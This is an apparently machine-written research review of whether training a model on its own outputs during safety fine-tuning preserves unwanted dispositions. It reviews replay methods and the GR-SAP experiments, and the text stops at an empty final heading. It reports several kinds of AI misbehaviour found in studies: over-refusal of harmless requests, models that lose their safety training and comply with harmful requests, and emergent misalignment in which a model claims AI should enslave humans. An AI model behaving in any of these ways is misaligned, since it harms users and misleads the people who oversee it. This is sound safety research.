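# Does self-generated replay preserve unwanted dispositions during safety fine-tuning?

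## Fine-tuning a model without its original training data

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that already works. A developer takes new examples, usually prompts paired with the answers the model should give, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make those answers more likely. Companies fine-tune models to teach them a programming language or a house style. They also do it to change unwanted behaviour, such as helping with crimes, flattering users or refusing harmless requests. A disposition is a tendency of this kind that appears across many prompts. A safety edit is training meant to remove or change one disposition while leaving the rest of the model as it was.

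It is hard to change one behaviour through fine-tuning without affecting others. The obvious method is to mix some of the original training examples in with the new ones, but the developer often does not have them. A common substitute is self-generated replay, in which the model produces examples of its own behaviour before the edit and the developer trains on them alongside the new examples. This preserves abilities well. But the model's output is a sample of everything it does, including the unwanted behaviour, so training on it may also preserve some of the unwanted disposition.

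A model's original training data is usually unavailable for fine-tuning. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on their openness, found them most opaque about training data and computing power, and the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The data can be missing even when a model's weights are downloadable. Of the four open models used in *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026), from the OLMo2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, only OLMo2 came with the examples its makers had used to align it.

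### What plain fine-tuning damages

Training a network only on new examples tends to destroy some of what it could do before. McCloskey and Cohen described this effect, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Learning* (Aleixo, Colonna and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to new patterns changing the same weights that old patterns depend on.

A model can lose its safety training in this way too. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* by training two chat models for a single pass on Alpaca, a public set of harmless, everyday instructions with helpful answers. Before and after this training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from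 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. The researchers offered two explanations and did not choose between them. The models may have forgotten their safety training, or helpfulness and harmlessness may be in tension, so that training for one weakens the other.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) later found larger effects from less data in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Their models initially complied with almost no harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the models complied with up to 85.7% of harmful requests, while their accuracy on a science quiz fell by only about 10%. Randomly chosen examples did about as much harm as those chosen because they conflicted most, or least, with the safety training.

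Researchers usually report such results with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Researchers use this term even when the requests involve no trick. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Test sets for over-refusal consist of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a python process" (*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, 2026). Another model normally judges the responses for both measures.

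Describing a model's refusal behavior requires both its over-refusal rate and its harmful-compliance rate. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation between the two (r = −0.032). A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model refused 0.26% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, did poorly on both, refusing 40.70% of harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to 11.70% of harmful ones.

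When a method keeps a model close to its original behavior, the result depends heavily on what that behavior was. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) reports this starting point for two popular models before any fine-tuning. Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 52.1% of harmful requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 5.8%, but it also refused 72.4% of the harmless prompts in a deliberately hard test set. Plain fine-tuning on code, German summaries and science questions then raised harmful compliance to an average of 68.7% for Mistral and 33.5% for Llama. It also cut Llama's refusals of the hard harmless prompts to 12.3%. This suggests that Llama lost much of its general tendency to refuse, so preserving its original behavior would have kept its unwarranted refusals along with its warranted ones.

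### Replay, distillation and the KL penalty

Replay means mixing examples of earlier behaviour into new training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted defence against forgetting. Robins introduced self-generated replay for small networks in the 1990s under the name pseudo-rehearsal, and the method has changed little since. The developer freezes a copy of the current model, obtains prompts or other inputs, records the frozen copy's answers, and adds these pairs to the new training data. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes combining both kinds of replay to fine-tune Nemotron 3 Super, an open model whose later-stage training data is public. The training mixture included some of that data, along with answers and reasoning from the unmodified model.

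Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested how well a model's own text can replace its original training data. They taught a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, using about 200,000 examples. To generate replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document. It produced text that resembled its early training data, such as the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python. With this text as replay, the model learned Verilog, and its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge barely fell. However, when they trained a very small model until it had almost no capacity left, it could not learn more Spanish without losing English, even with replay.

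Their method compares probabilities, as some forms of distillation do. In distillation, one model, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the student can learn either from text the teacher has written or from the teacher's full list of probabilities. Self-distillation uses the same model, or an earlier copy of it, as the teacher. The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more.

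Training on text sampled from the old model gives, on average, the same signal as training on its full probabilities. The divergence of the new model from the old one is the average of log old(x) − log new(x) over texts x that the old model writes. The old model is frozen, so training cannot change log old(x) and can only reduce the average of −log new(x), which is the ordinary training loss on the old model's text. The full probabilities give a less noisy signal because a sampled answer records only one choice at each position.

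A safety edit with self-generated replay then minimises

L(new) = L_edit(new) + w · KL(old ‖ new),

where L_edit is the loss on the edit examples, the divergence is an average over the replay prompts, and w sets how much the replay counts relative to the edit. The added term is an anchor, a part of the objective that holds the new model close to the old one. Marek and colleagues used w = 10 where they wanted as little forgetting as possible. Fang and colleagues set the weight through the mixture: if replay makes up a share r of the training examples, then w = r/(1−r), and their usual share of one tenth gives w ≈ 0.11.

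Marek and colleagues define forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data. This definition is sensible for knowledge of science, but it also counts the loss of a bad habit as forgetting. The anchor in the formula resists both kinds of loss in the same way.

### The simplest case

Suppose that on some prompt the model can do only two things, behave or misbehave. The old model misbehaves with probability p, and the new one will misbehave with probability q. The edit examples show only good behaviour, so their loss is −log(1−q). The same prompt also appears in the replay, which contributes −w[p log q + (1−p) log(1−q)] plus a constant. To find the best q, set the derivative of the sum to zero:

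(1 + w(1−p))/(1−q) = wp/q, and therefore q = wp/(1+w).

At the optimum, the misbehaviour rate is a weighted average of the edit's target of zero, which has weight 1, and the replay's target of p, which has weight w. With Mistral's 52% as p, equal weights leave the model misbehaving 26% of the time. The rate is about 5% at w = 0.1 and 47% at w = 10, where the edit has almost no effect. If replay makes up a fraction r of the training mixture, the optimum is r times p, so a mixture that is one-tenth replay preserves a tenth of the misbehaviour. The same arithmetic applies to over-refusal, where equal weights would reduce Llama's 72.4% to 36%.

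Mistral's 52% is an average over many harmful requests, some of which it may always accept and others never. The calculation still works because the formula is linear in p and so holds for averages. However, it assumes that answers are sampled at random according to the model's probabilities. If the developer always takes the most probable answer, then in this two-option case any w below 1 gives no visible misbehaviour, although the model still assigns misbehaviour some probability.

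The direction of the divergence also matters. KL(old ‖ new) grows without limit as the new model's probability for something the old model often did goes to zero, so q stays above zero while p and w are positive. Some methods use the reverse, KL(new ‖ old), which averages over the new model's answers and stays finite as that probability goes to zero. In the same problem, it gives 23% at w = 1 but about 0.005% at w = 0.1. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used neither; their anchor is the squared difference between the two models' raw scores for each token. So wp/(1+w) is a guide to what one common objective favours, and measured rates may differ from it.

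### Why real training departs from the formula

The calculation covers only prompts that receive both the edit and replay signals. If the edit and replay prompts were entirely separate, and the model could learn its behaviour on each prompt independently, it could stop misbehaving on the edit prompts and still misbehave at the old rate p on the replay prompts.

What a real model learns on one set of prompts can spread to others in surprising ways. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, claiming for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With the newer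 GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. Their fine-tuned models still mostly refused openly harmful requests, so the attack success rate alone could have missed the change. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it is still unclear why such narrow data has such broad effects, and nobody has yet tested the several competing explanations against one another on equal terms.

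This can help or hurt a safety edit. Good behaviour on a few hundred edit prompts may spread to prompts the developer never thought of, and reduce misbehaviour below the level the formula predicts. Behaviour in the replayed answers spreads too, so a handful of bad answers could sustain the disposition well beyond the prompts on which they appear.

### Visible, missed and suppressed dispositions

How much the formula can tell us depends on whether the replay contains the disposition in the first place.

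A disposition is visible when it shows in the replayed answers. If Mistral answers harmful requests, about half of its answers will comply, and unless someone filters those out, the developer will train the new model to comply too. Here the anchor and the edit conflict directly, and wp/(1+w) describes the compromise between them.

Replay data misses a disposition the model still has when the replay prompts do not bring it out. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) illustrates this, though it did not study replay. It fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The repaired model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that resembled the coding data, misalignment came back on two of the eight questions. Replay data collected from that model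 with everyday prompts would probably have shown no misalignment, even though the model was still misaligned in some contexts.

A disposition is suppressed when earlier training has stopped the behaviour, even on prompts that used to produce it, but the basis for it survives in the weights. The best evidence for this in these papers concerns a good disposition, refusal. Guo and colleagues studied models that had stopped refusing after benign fine-tuning, decoding the intermediate layers as if they were the final output. The refusal signal still rose from layer to layer, but a stronger compliance signal now outweighed it. A few safety examples brought refusal back, and even a fixed refusal-style opening, with no change to the weights, could halve the attack success rate. Harmful dispositions can probably be suppressed in the same way.

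If a disposition is missed or suppressed in the replay data, the replay loss does not reward the bad behaviour. Suppose two fine-tuned models give identical answers to every replay prompt, but only one has kept the disposition. Their replay loss is the same. Whether training removes the disposition depends on the starting weights, what the edit examples cover, and how far the disposition relies on the same internal mechanisms as abilities that the anchor protects. The disposition may usually stay, since training starts from the old weights and the anchor adds little pressure to move far from them, but this is a guess that only experiments can settle.

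Such experiments need a model whose disposition is known beforehand, so researchers often make one, called a model organism, by fine-tuning a language model to show a particular behaviour, such as a bias or a response to a secret trigger. This fine-tuning can also damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared two organisms that each showed their implanted behaviour 71% of the time. In ordinary conversation, one answered normally and the other repeated itself. If an edit appears to remove the behaviour from a damaged organism like the second, the damage may be part of the reason.

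## Pseudo-rehearsal and generative replay from 1995 to 2024

Anthony Robins's original pseudo-rehearsal method, from 1995, used random replay inputs. Before teaching the network anything new, the experimenter generated these inputs, such as strings of ones and zeros, and recorded the network's outputs. The experimenter then mixed these pairs with the new examples, treating the network's old outputs as correct whether or not they were good.

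*Pseudorehearsal in value function approximation* (Marochko, Johard and Mazzara, 2017) reports that random inputs almost completely eliminated forgetting in Robins's experiments, even though they look nothing like the data the network learned from. Robins's explanation was that the earlier training has shaped the weights, so even a random input produces activity in the deeper layers like that produced by real data.

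Frean and Robins (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in simple networks*, gave the method its first formal analysis and arrived at a different explanation. Take a single unit whose output is the weighted sum w·x of its inputs. An ordinary training step on a new input b, with error e, adds a multiple of e·b to the weights. This shifts the output on any other input x in proportion to b·x, the overlap between the two inputs. To protect x, one can use this change instead:

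Δw = e · [b(x·x) − x(x·b)] / [(b·b)(x·x) − (b·x)²].

The product Δw·b equals e, so the step corrects the new error. The product Δw·x is zero, so the output on x stays the same, whether or not it was right. In pseudo-rehearsal, x is a made-up input, and Frean and Robins suggested that such inputs approximate the mean of the real ones. Real inputs overlap largely because they share that mean. When the step is orthogonal to the mean, only each input's difference from the mean affects how much its output changes. In many dimensions these differences are nearly orthogonal to each other, so learning one input hardly disturbs the others. Using the mean itself as x worked at least as well as using random inputs.

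The method was also fragile. Marochko and colleagues tried it on a network learning to balance a pole on a cart. Without replay, the network kept the pole up for about 500 steps per attempt. Mixing in 50 random inputs, renewed every 50 attempts, raised this to about 2,030 steps. Using 10 inputs, renewed at every attempt, cut it to 66, below the 218 steps achieved by random moves. These results come from single runs. In one of the two set-ups where the researchers averaged ten runs, the network did better without replay than with any version of pseudo-rehearsal.

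### Old answers to new images

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, did without made-up inputs. They started from an image classifier and wanted to add a new task, such as telling bird species apart, without the original photographs. They first ran the new task's images through the old network and recorded the probabilities it gave to the old categories. A picture of a finch thus came with two targets, the correct species and the old network's opinion of which ImageNet object it showed. They then added output units for the new task and trained the whole network on

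L = L_new + λ · L_old,

plus a small penalty on large weights. L_old is the cross-entropy between the recorded and current probabilities, so λ plays the part of w in the earlier formula. Li and Hoiem usually set it to 1. Before comparing the probabilities they took the square root of each and rescaled them to sum to one, which turns 90% and 10% into 75% and 25% and gives the less likely categories more influence.

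The network began with about 57.0% accuracy on ImageNet. Plain fine-tuning on the bird images reduced this to 50.9%, Learning without Forgetting to 54.7%, and joint training with the original photographs to 55.3%. Accuracy on the birds was slightly higher with the recorded answers than without them. Matching outputs worked better than keeping the weights near their old values, probably because many small changes in the weights can add up to a large change in the output.

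The results depended on the inputs, though. When the new task was handwritten digits, ImageNet accuracy fell to 49.8%, compared with 57.0% for joint training, because the old network's outputs on digits contain little information about how it recognises objects. An unwanted disposition might erode in a similar way if the replay inputs don't elicit it. But even plain fine-tuning on digits left ImageNet accuracy at 47.0%, so most of an ability can survive without any protection, and a disposition might too.

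### Generated inputs

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, trained a second network, the generator, to supply the inputs. It was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a rival network cannot tell from real ones. They called the network that does the task the solver. When a new task arrives, the old generator produces images like the earlier data, the old solver labels them, and a new solver trains on these pairs and the new examples. A new generator trains on the generated and new images so that it can replace all the earlier data when the next task arrives.

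This kept accuracy almost at its full level on a series of scrambled-digit tasks. Robins's method of pairing random noise with recorded outputs did not reduce forgetting on those tasks. *Pseudo Rehearsal using non photo-realistic images* (Suri and Yeturu, 2020) similarly found that random inputs were hardly better than no rehearsal for pictures of clothing. However, a generator's usefulness depends on the quality of its images, and Shin and colleagues lost some accuracy when they moved from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers.

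To make replay images, Suri and Yeturu started from random images, kept the quarter that their network most confidently assigned to a given class, then mutated and recombined these over many generations. The results still looked like noise to a person, but replaying them preserved performance on the clothing task almost perfectly. New networks trained only on these images recognised real clothing with up to 81% accuracy, compared with 91% for networks trained on the original pictures and 24% for networks trained on a GAN's realistic ones. So inspecting replay data by eye may reveal very little about what a network will learn from it.

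### Language models as their own generators

A language model can both generate inputs and answer them, so it needs no separate generator. Sun, Ho and Lee (2019) used this approach in *LAMOL* with the smallest GPT-2 model. They trained it to answer questions and to write a complete example, with a passage, a question and an answer, when given a special opening marker. Before each new task, the model wrote examples of the earlier tasks, a fifth as many as the new task contained. Sun and colleagues discarded only malformed examples, at most 1% of the total, and did not check whether the answers were right.

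The experiments covered three tasks (judging sentiment, labelling the roles of words in a sentence, and tracking a dialogue) in all six possible orders. Plain fine-tuning averaged 39.3 out of 100. Self-written replay averaged 79.7, compared with 81.0 for replay with the same amount of real data and 81.5 for training on all three tasks together.

With self-written replay, an early task's share of the training data can still shrink over a long series of tasks. If replay amounts to 1% of each new task and the model uses the same marker for every task, the first task makes up about 1% of the data during the second task but only about 0.01% during the third. Sun and colleagues therefore also tried a separate marker for each task, which divides the replay evenly among the earlier tasks.

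### Self-Synthesized Rehearsal

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) presents SSR, a replay method for published models whose training data is unavailable. SSR uses two versions of the model.

The first version is the model as it was before the series of fine-tuning stages began. Huang and colleagues prompt it with two examples of an earlier task, and it writes a new one through in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. They vary the prompt examples and their order to generate many different new examples. They use the starting model because fine-tuning on specific tasks weakens in-context learning. The prompt examples can come from the old training data, of which the main experiments used 1%, or a person can write them.

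The starting model's answers are often poor, and it has not learned the later tasks. So in the second step, the latest model replaces each answer with a new one generated from the same input.

The third step picks a varied subset. K-means clustering sorts the examples into 20 groups, and the researchers keep those nearest each group's centre, up to a tenth of the original dataset's size. They reuse this set in all later stages without regenerating it, so each task's replay contains answers from the model that had just learned that task. Li and Hoiem instead re-recorded the old answers before each new task, from a network that had already drifted. On-policy self-distillation, a later approach, has the model generate the text during training.

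Huang and colleagues trained three models on five tasks in turn: answering questions, writing questions, judging sentiment, summarising and translating. They scored the outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer in the same order. The table gives the final scores, averaged over the five tasks and three task orders.

| Training method | Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-7b-chat | Alpaca-7b |
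|---|---|---|---|
| All five tasks together | 53.05 | 52.81 | 52.79 |
| One after another, no replay | 19.03 | 32.30 | 32.75 |
| Best result with real old data | 50.32 | 50.92 | 50.68 |
| SSR | 52.16 | 52.58 | 52.20 |

SSR scored about 1.5 to 2 points higher than replay of real data and came within a point of training on all the tasks at once. With ten tasks, Llama-2-7b scored 63.23 with SSR, 61.49 with the best real-data replay and 17.33 without replay. SSR preserved general abilities less completely. Alpaca-7b's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell from 41.0% to 37.1% with SSR, about the same as with real-data replay, and to 34.1% without replay.

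To find out why a model's own answers worked better than the real ones, Huang and colleagues took real inputs from the old data and had the latest model rewrite the answers. This also beat replay with the original answers. They suggest that text to which the model already assigns high probability interferes less with new learning. Which model wrote the inputs mattered much less. When the older Llama-7b wrote them for Llama-2-7b, the score in one task order was 52.71 instead of 52.61. But scores fell and forgetting increased when the researchers kept the starting model's answers instead of having the latest model rewrite them.

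For a safety edit, this means the choice of model to write the answers probably matters most, because the model that writes the inputs affects only which habits can appear.

### Reconstructing a model's instruction data

SSR still needs a few examples of what the model learned before, but the method in Ding and Wang (2025), *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, needs none. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continued with a plausible user request. They repeated this 100,000 times and treated the requests as an approximation of the instructions in Meta's unpublished fine-tuning data. The requests included many coding, mathematics and reasoning tasks, which are scarcer in many public datasets. Marek and colleagues later prompted a model in much the same way, using a marker that opens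 a document.

In the full method, Llama, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct each wrote three answers to every request, all three models graded the nine candidates, and the best-rated one went into the replay. The final mixture was 83% replay and 17% medical questions. Llama averaged 39.00 on four general tests before training on this mixture and 39.21 afterwards. Replay from eight public datasets gave averages between 35.91 and 38.81. When Llama alone wrote and chose the answers, the average was 38.81 with one answer per request and 39.06 with the best of three.

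These last versions differ little in test scores, but the choice between them could matter a good deal for dispositions. A single unfiltered answer from Llama preserves Llama's own behaviour, while the full method brings in the behaviour of two other models and favours answers the graders rate highly. The grading criteria included qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and clarity, so the filter could even favour an answer that complies with a harmful request over a refusal. Ding and Wang did not test this. Fang and colleagues' GR-SAP later used models to generate data specifically for safety.

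### Accuracy and copied mistakes

All these experiments on forgetting measured success by performance on the old tasks, which does not show whether the new model inherited the old one's errors. In Shin and colleagues' formulas, the replay term in training compares the new solver's response with the old solver's, while the test compares it with the true label. If both solvers classify a smudged 4 as a 9, this counts as perfect agreement in training, and the test shows no loss because the old solver made the same error. Even in their ideal case, which replayed the real old images, the labels came from the old solver.

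Researchers noticed that these labels could be wrong, but they treated the errors as a source of lost accuracy. *Marginal Replay vs Conditional Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) recommends avoiding the labelling step because it relies on a "possibly less-than-perfect classifier". Aleixo and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises only cats and dogs and is about to learn birds. If a randomly generated image resembles a bird, the old network will label it a cat or a dog, and replaying it will contradict the new training. Safety fine-tuning faces the same conflict when the replayed samples show the unwanted disposition.

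There is little direct evidence that replay copied the old network's particular mistakes. Shin and colleagues trained a chain of five solvers on handwritten digits, each from scratch. Only the first saw real data, and each of the others learned from generated images labelled by the one before. Accuracy fell from 98.81% in the first solver to 98.56% in the fifth, or from 119 to 144 mistakes per 10,000 digits. The fifth may have inherited many of its mistakes, but the researchers did not report how many it shared with the earlier solvers.

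Suri and Yeturu came closer with an agreement score, the share of test images on which two networks give the same answer, right or wrong. On images of clothing, a network trained on their noise-like images agreed with one trained on the real pictures 81.0% of the time. But they did not count shared mistakes separately. Given this score and the accuracies of 81% and 91% from their other experiment, the network trained on noise-like images could have copied anywhere from none to about half of the other network's mistakes.

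In the SSR experiment without rewritten answers, the starting model's poor answers lowered the final scores. This is the clearest sign that flaws in replayed answers reach the new model. Huang and colleagues note that generated examples may contain unsafe content. One of their three models, Llama-2-7b-chat, had been through safety training, but they did not measure how often it refused harmful or harmless requests before or after the five tasks.

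## Generating safety data from the model itself: the GR-SAP experiments

Fang and colleagues tested whether training a model on its own text can preserve its refusals as well as its skills. In their method, GR-SAP (Generative Replay for Safety Alignment Preservation), the model writes harmful requests and answers them, and the developer mixes the results into ordinary task training. The task data is harmless, but training on it alone would weaken the model's tendency to refuse, a good disposition that the replay is meant to protect. However, the model doesn't always refuse when it should, so some of its answers show the compliance that its safety training was supposed to remove.

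### Getting the model to write harmful requests

A model given only the marker that opens a user's turn, as in Ding and Wang's experiments, tends to produce text like the data from late in its training, because developers usually introduce the marker then. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) collected a million such outputs from an OLMo2 model and searched its published training data for the example closest in meaning to each one. Many outputs were nearly identical to a training example, differing only in details such as the wrong options in a multiple-choice question. The researchers concluded that training on a model's outputs is partly training on its original data. If so, self-generated replay could preserve safety training even when the people fine-tuning the model have never seen the original safety data.

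The opening marker gives no control over the topic, so Fang and colleagues wrote a more specific prompt. They told the model that it had refused a request in some area, such as theft or self-harm, and asked it to repeat the request. They also supplied the first words of the reply, up to an open quotation mark, so that the model would continue with the request itself. They ran this prompt 512 times for each of 38 areas, producing 19,456 candidate queries. They then removed near-duplicates, queries with little connection to their area, and the most predictable 5% and least predictable 5%, as measured by a small language model.

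The model answered the queries as if a new user had sent them. Usually, less than a tenth of its answers were unsafe. This share may understate the problem, because the prompt calls for requests the model associates with refusing. Llama 3 agreed to describe a murder scene in vivid detail for a crime novel, and Mistral wrote an insulting passage about an invented man.

### Correcting the unsafe answers

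Fang and colleagues ran every answer through WildGuard, a separate guard model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. When WildGuard flagged an answer as unsafe, they gave the original model the same query again, adding that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. They then replaced the flagged answer with the refusal the model wrote. Self-Synthesized Rehearsal also had a model rewrite answers, but it did so to keep them accurate and didn't check whether they were safe.

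Replay made up a tenth of the training examples, and half of the replay was corrected answers where there were enough of them. For the mathematics tasks, which had 7,168 training examples, that was about 717 replay examples, including up to 358 corrected answers. A random sample would have included fewer than 72 of these difficult queries. So besides correcting the model's failures, the method can train on those queries at least five times as often as random sampling would.

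### Harmful answers with and without GR-SAP

The experiments covered four models and five tasks: two sets of mathematics problems, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and medical exam questions. Fang and colleagues ran each combination three times, then gave the models requests from four safety test sets. The harmful score is the percentage of answers that WildGuard flagged as unsafe.

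They also tried replaying only the examples labelled safe from two public safety datasets, AEGIS and *BeaverTails* (2023). For OLMo2 they could use the original safety data too. The table gives harmful scores averaged over the tasks and test sets.

| Replay mixed into task training | OLMo2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any task training | 0.60 | 3.73 | 12.39 | 37.25 |
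| None | 0.95 | 6.28 | 16.41 | 45.54 |
| AEGIS | 2.53 | 3.62 | 11.78 | 12.81 |
| *BeaverTails* | 14.01 | 31.60 | 42.21 | 43.42 |
| Original safety data | 0.60 | – | – | – |
| GR-SAP | 0.50 | 0.58 | 10.70 | 13.68 |

GR-SAP made all four models safer than they had been before task training, rather than only preserving their earlier behaviour. It usually lowered task accuracy by less than one percentage point. The exception was Mistral, whose accuracy on the pronoun task fell from 82.4% to 73.1%, though its runs varied widely.

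Most of Qwen2.5's starting score came from one test set, WildJailbreak, whose prompts hide harmful requests inside role-play and other disguises. The model gave unsafe answers to 41.5% of those prompts and to at most 6.5% of those in any other set.

Replay from BeaverTails made three of the models much less safe than task training alone. Fang and colleagues blame low-quality or noisy examples. The dataset's crowdworkers labelled only 44.64% of its question-answer pairs safe, and they agreed on that label 81.68% of the time. *Representation Noising* (2024) reports that the dataset's makers used another model, Alpaca-7B, to produce the harmful answers. Another possible cause is that many of the safe examples are helpful answers to alarming questions, which would teach a model to answer such questions instead of refusing them.

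Even carefully chosen safety data can fail to cover the behaviour that needs protecting. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), fine-tuning four models on acceptable answers about research made them behave worse on privacy-sensitive questions. Adding general safety data did not reliably prevent this, even at four times the amount of task data.

### The alignment residual

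Fang and colleagues argue that their generated data is a good substitute for the original safety data, and they support this with a formula. Let D_s be the distribution of queries in the original data and μ_s(y|x) the probability of answer y to query x in that data. Let D_g be the distribution of generated queries and P_old the old model's answer probabilities. Then

KL(original ‖ generated) = KL(D_s ‖ D_g) + E[KL(μ_s(·|x) ‖ P_old(·|x))],

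where E is the average over queries x from the original data. The formula follows from the definition of the divergence, because the probability of a query-answer pair is the product of two probabilities and the logarithm turns the product into a sum.

The first term is the query shift, which Fang and colleagues call minimal based on MAUVE scores. MAUVE measures how similar two collections of text are, from 0 to 1. The generated queries scored 0.455 against OLMo2's original safety queries, while three public datasets scored between 0.252 and 0.316. The generated queries are therefore the best substitute of the four, but 0.455 is still far from 1. Nobody outside the companies that built the other three models can check their scores.

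The second term, the alignment residual, measures how far the model falls short of its own safety training. Fang and colleagues consider it negligible because large language models have strong representational power. But a model can be able to represent the right answers without having learned to give them. Every harmful request that the model was trained to refuse but still sometimes answers adds to the residual, so treating the residual as negligible assumes that the model has very little of the unwanted disposition.

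A result in Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, shows how large the residual must be. Suppose the original data contains only safe answers, and the model answers a given query unsafely with probability p. Then

KL(μ_s ‖ P_old) = −log(1−p) + KL(μ_s ‖ P_safe),

where P_safe is the model's distribution over its safe answers alone, rescaled to sum to one. The last term is never negative, so the residual is at least −log(1−p). If the starting harmful scores are a fair guide to p, that minimum is 0.006 for OLMo2, 0.04 for Llama 3 and 0.47 for Mistral. The averages cause no problem here, since the curve bends upwards and variation between queries can only raise the minimum. So "negligible" may be a fair description of OLMo2's residual, but it is a poor one of Mistral's.

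Fang and colleagues' second theorem limits how much worse the new model can predict the original safety data after task training. They took it from *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025). The limit is the sum of several terms. One is proportional to 1/w, where w is the replay weight, and the others grow with the query shift and the residual, so raising w shrinks only the first. The proof works for replay answers from any source. It assumes that some setting of the model's parameters would produce the original answers, but not that training has found that setting, so it gives no reason to expect a small residual.

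Chen and colleagues' own experiment also suggests that the source of the answers matters. They used general instructions answered by GPT-4 as a stand-in for safety data. Replaying GPT-4's answers to a second set of instructions preserved this training better than replaying an older OpenAI model's answers to the same instructions. But they measured prediction loss and did not test responses to harmful requests.

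### Keeping, dropping or revising unsafe answers

To find out which part of GR-SAP made the difference, Fang and colleagues repeated the experiments on Llama 3 and OLMo2 with different versions of the replay. These are the average harmful scores:

| Replay | Llama 3 | OLMo2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 0.95 |
| All queries and answers as generated | 5.91 | 0.55 |
| Filtered queries, all answers kept | 5.99 | 0.57 |
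| Filtered queries, unsafe answers dropped | 4.99 | 0.55 |
| Filtered queries, unsafe answers revised | 0.58 | 0.50 |

For OLMo2, which was already very safe, raw self-replay brought the harmful score back to about its starting value of 0.60, and revising the answers added little. For Llama 3, raw replay barely helped. It lowered the harmful score by 0.37 points compared with no replay, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.72 between raw-replay runs, and the score stayed well above its starting value of 3.73.

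Copied unsafe answers can't fully explain Llama 3's result, because the score was still 4.99 after Fang and colleagues removed them. The remaining examples may have been too easy, since they show the model refusing requests it already refuses.

Dropping an unsafe answer also removes its query, so the queries most likely to be lost are those where the model most needs correcting. If the old model answers a query unsafely with probability p and one answer is sampled, raw replay trains the new model towards the same rate p. Dropping unsafe answers makes the target zero, but the query stays in the data only with probability 1−p. A query that the model answers unsafely nine times out of ten keeps a tenth of its weight on average, and one that it always answers unsafely disappears. Revising unsafe answers also makes the target zero, but keeps the query at full weight.

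Lee and colleagues found a similar gap between dropping unsafe answers and correcting them with Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before it answers. In one version, they sampled five answers to each query and kept the query only if a guard approved all five. A query that the model answers safely half the time would be kept about 3% of the time. In the other version, they told the model to refuse the harmful requests, then trained it on the guard-approved refusals with that instruction removed. The average of three harmful-answer rates and one over-refusal rate was 19.6% before training, 21.3% after training on the filtered answers and 4.5% after training on the prompted refusals.

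The GR-SAP ablation doesn't separate the effect of revising answers from that of over-sampling the difficult queries. Fang and colleagues did not test revised answers at their natural frequency, where they would have made up less than 1% of the training examples. More replay did not always help. Raising its share from 10% to 30% increased Llama 3's harmful score on WildJailbreak from 0.86 to 8.07 after training on one of the mathematics sets. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra data introduced noise. The supply of corrected answers may also have run short, leaving a larger share of easy examples.

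The evidence on raw self-replay comes from two models. It kept a safe model about as safe as before and did little for a less safe one, and it did not clearly remove the initial harmful compliance in either. As Fang and colleagues point out, GR-SAP can make a model safer than it originally was, but this improvement depends on an outside judge, so the experiments cannot show that a model can correct itself through replay alone.

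If WildGuard, the judge, misses an unsafe answer, that answer goes into the replay data as a good example. A guard that only reads text may miss traits that the text does not show. WildGuard also scored the final tests, so any blind spot would have affected both the training and the measurement. Guard models can disagree. For example, WildGuard flagged 31.4% of Mistral's original answers to the BeaverTails test questions as unsafe, while another guard, Llama-Guard-3, flagged 8.9%.

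### Refusals of harmless requests

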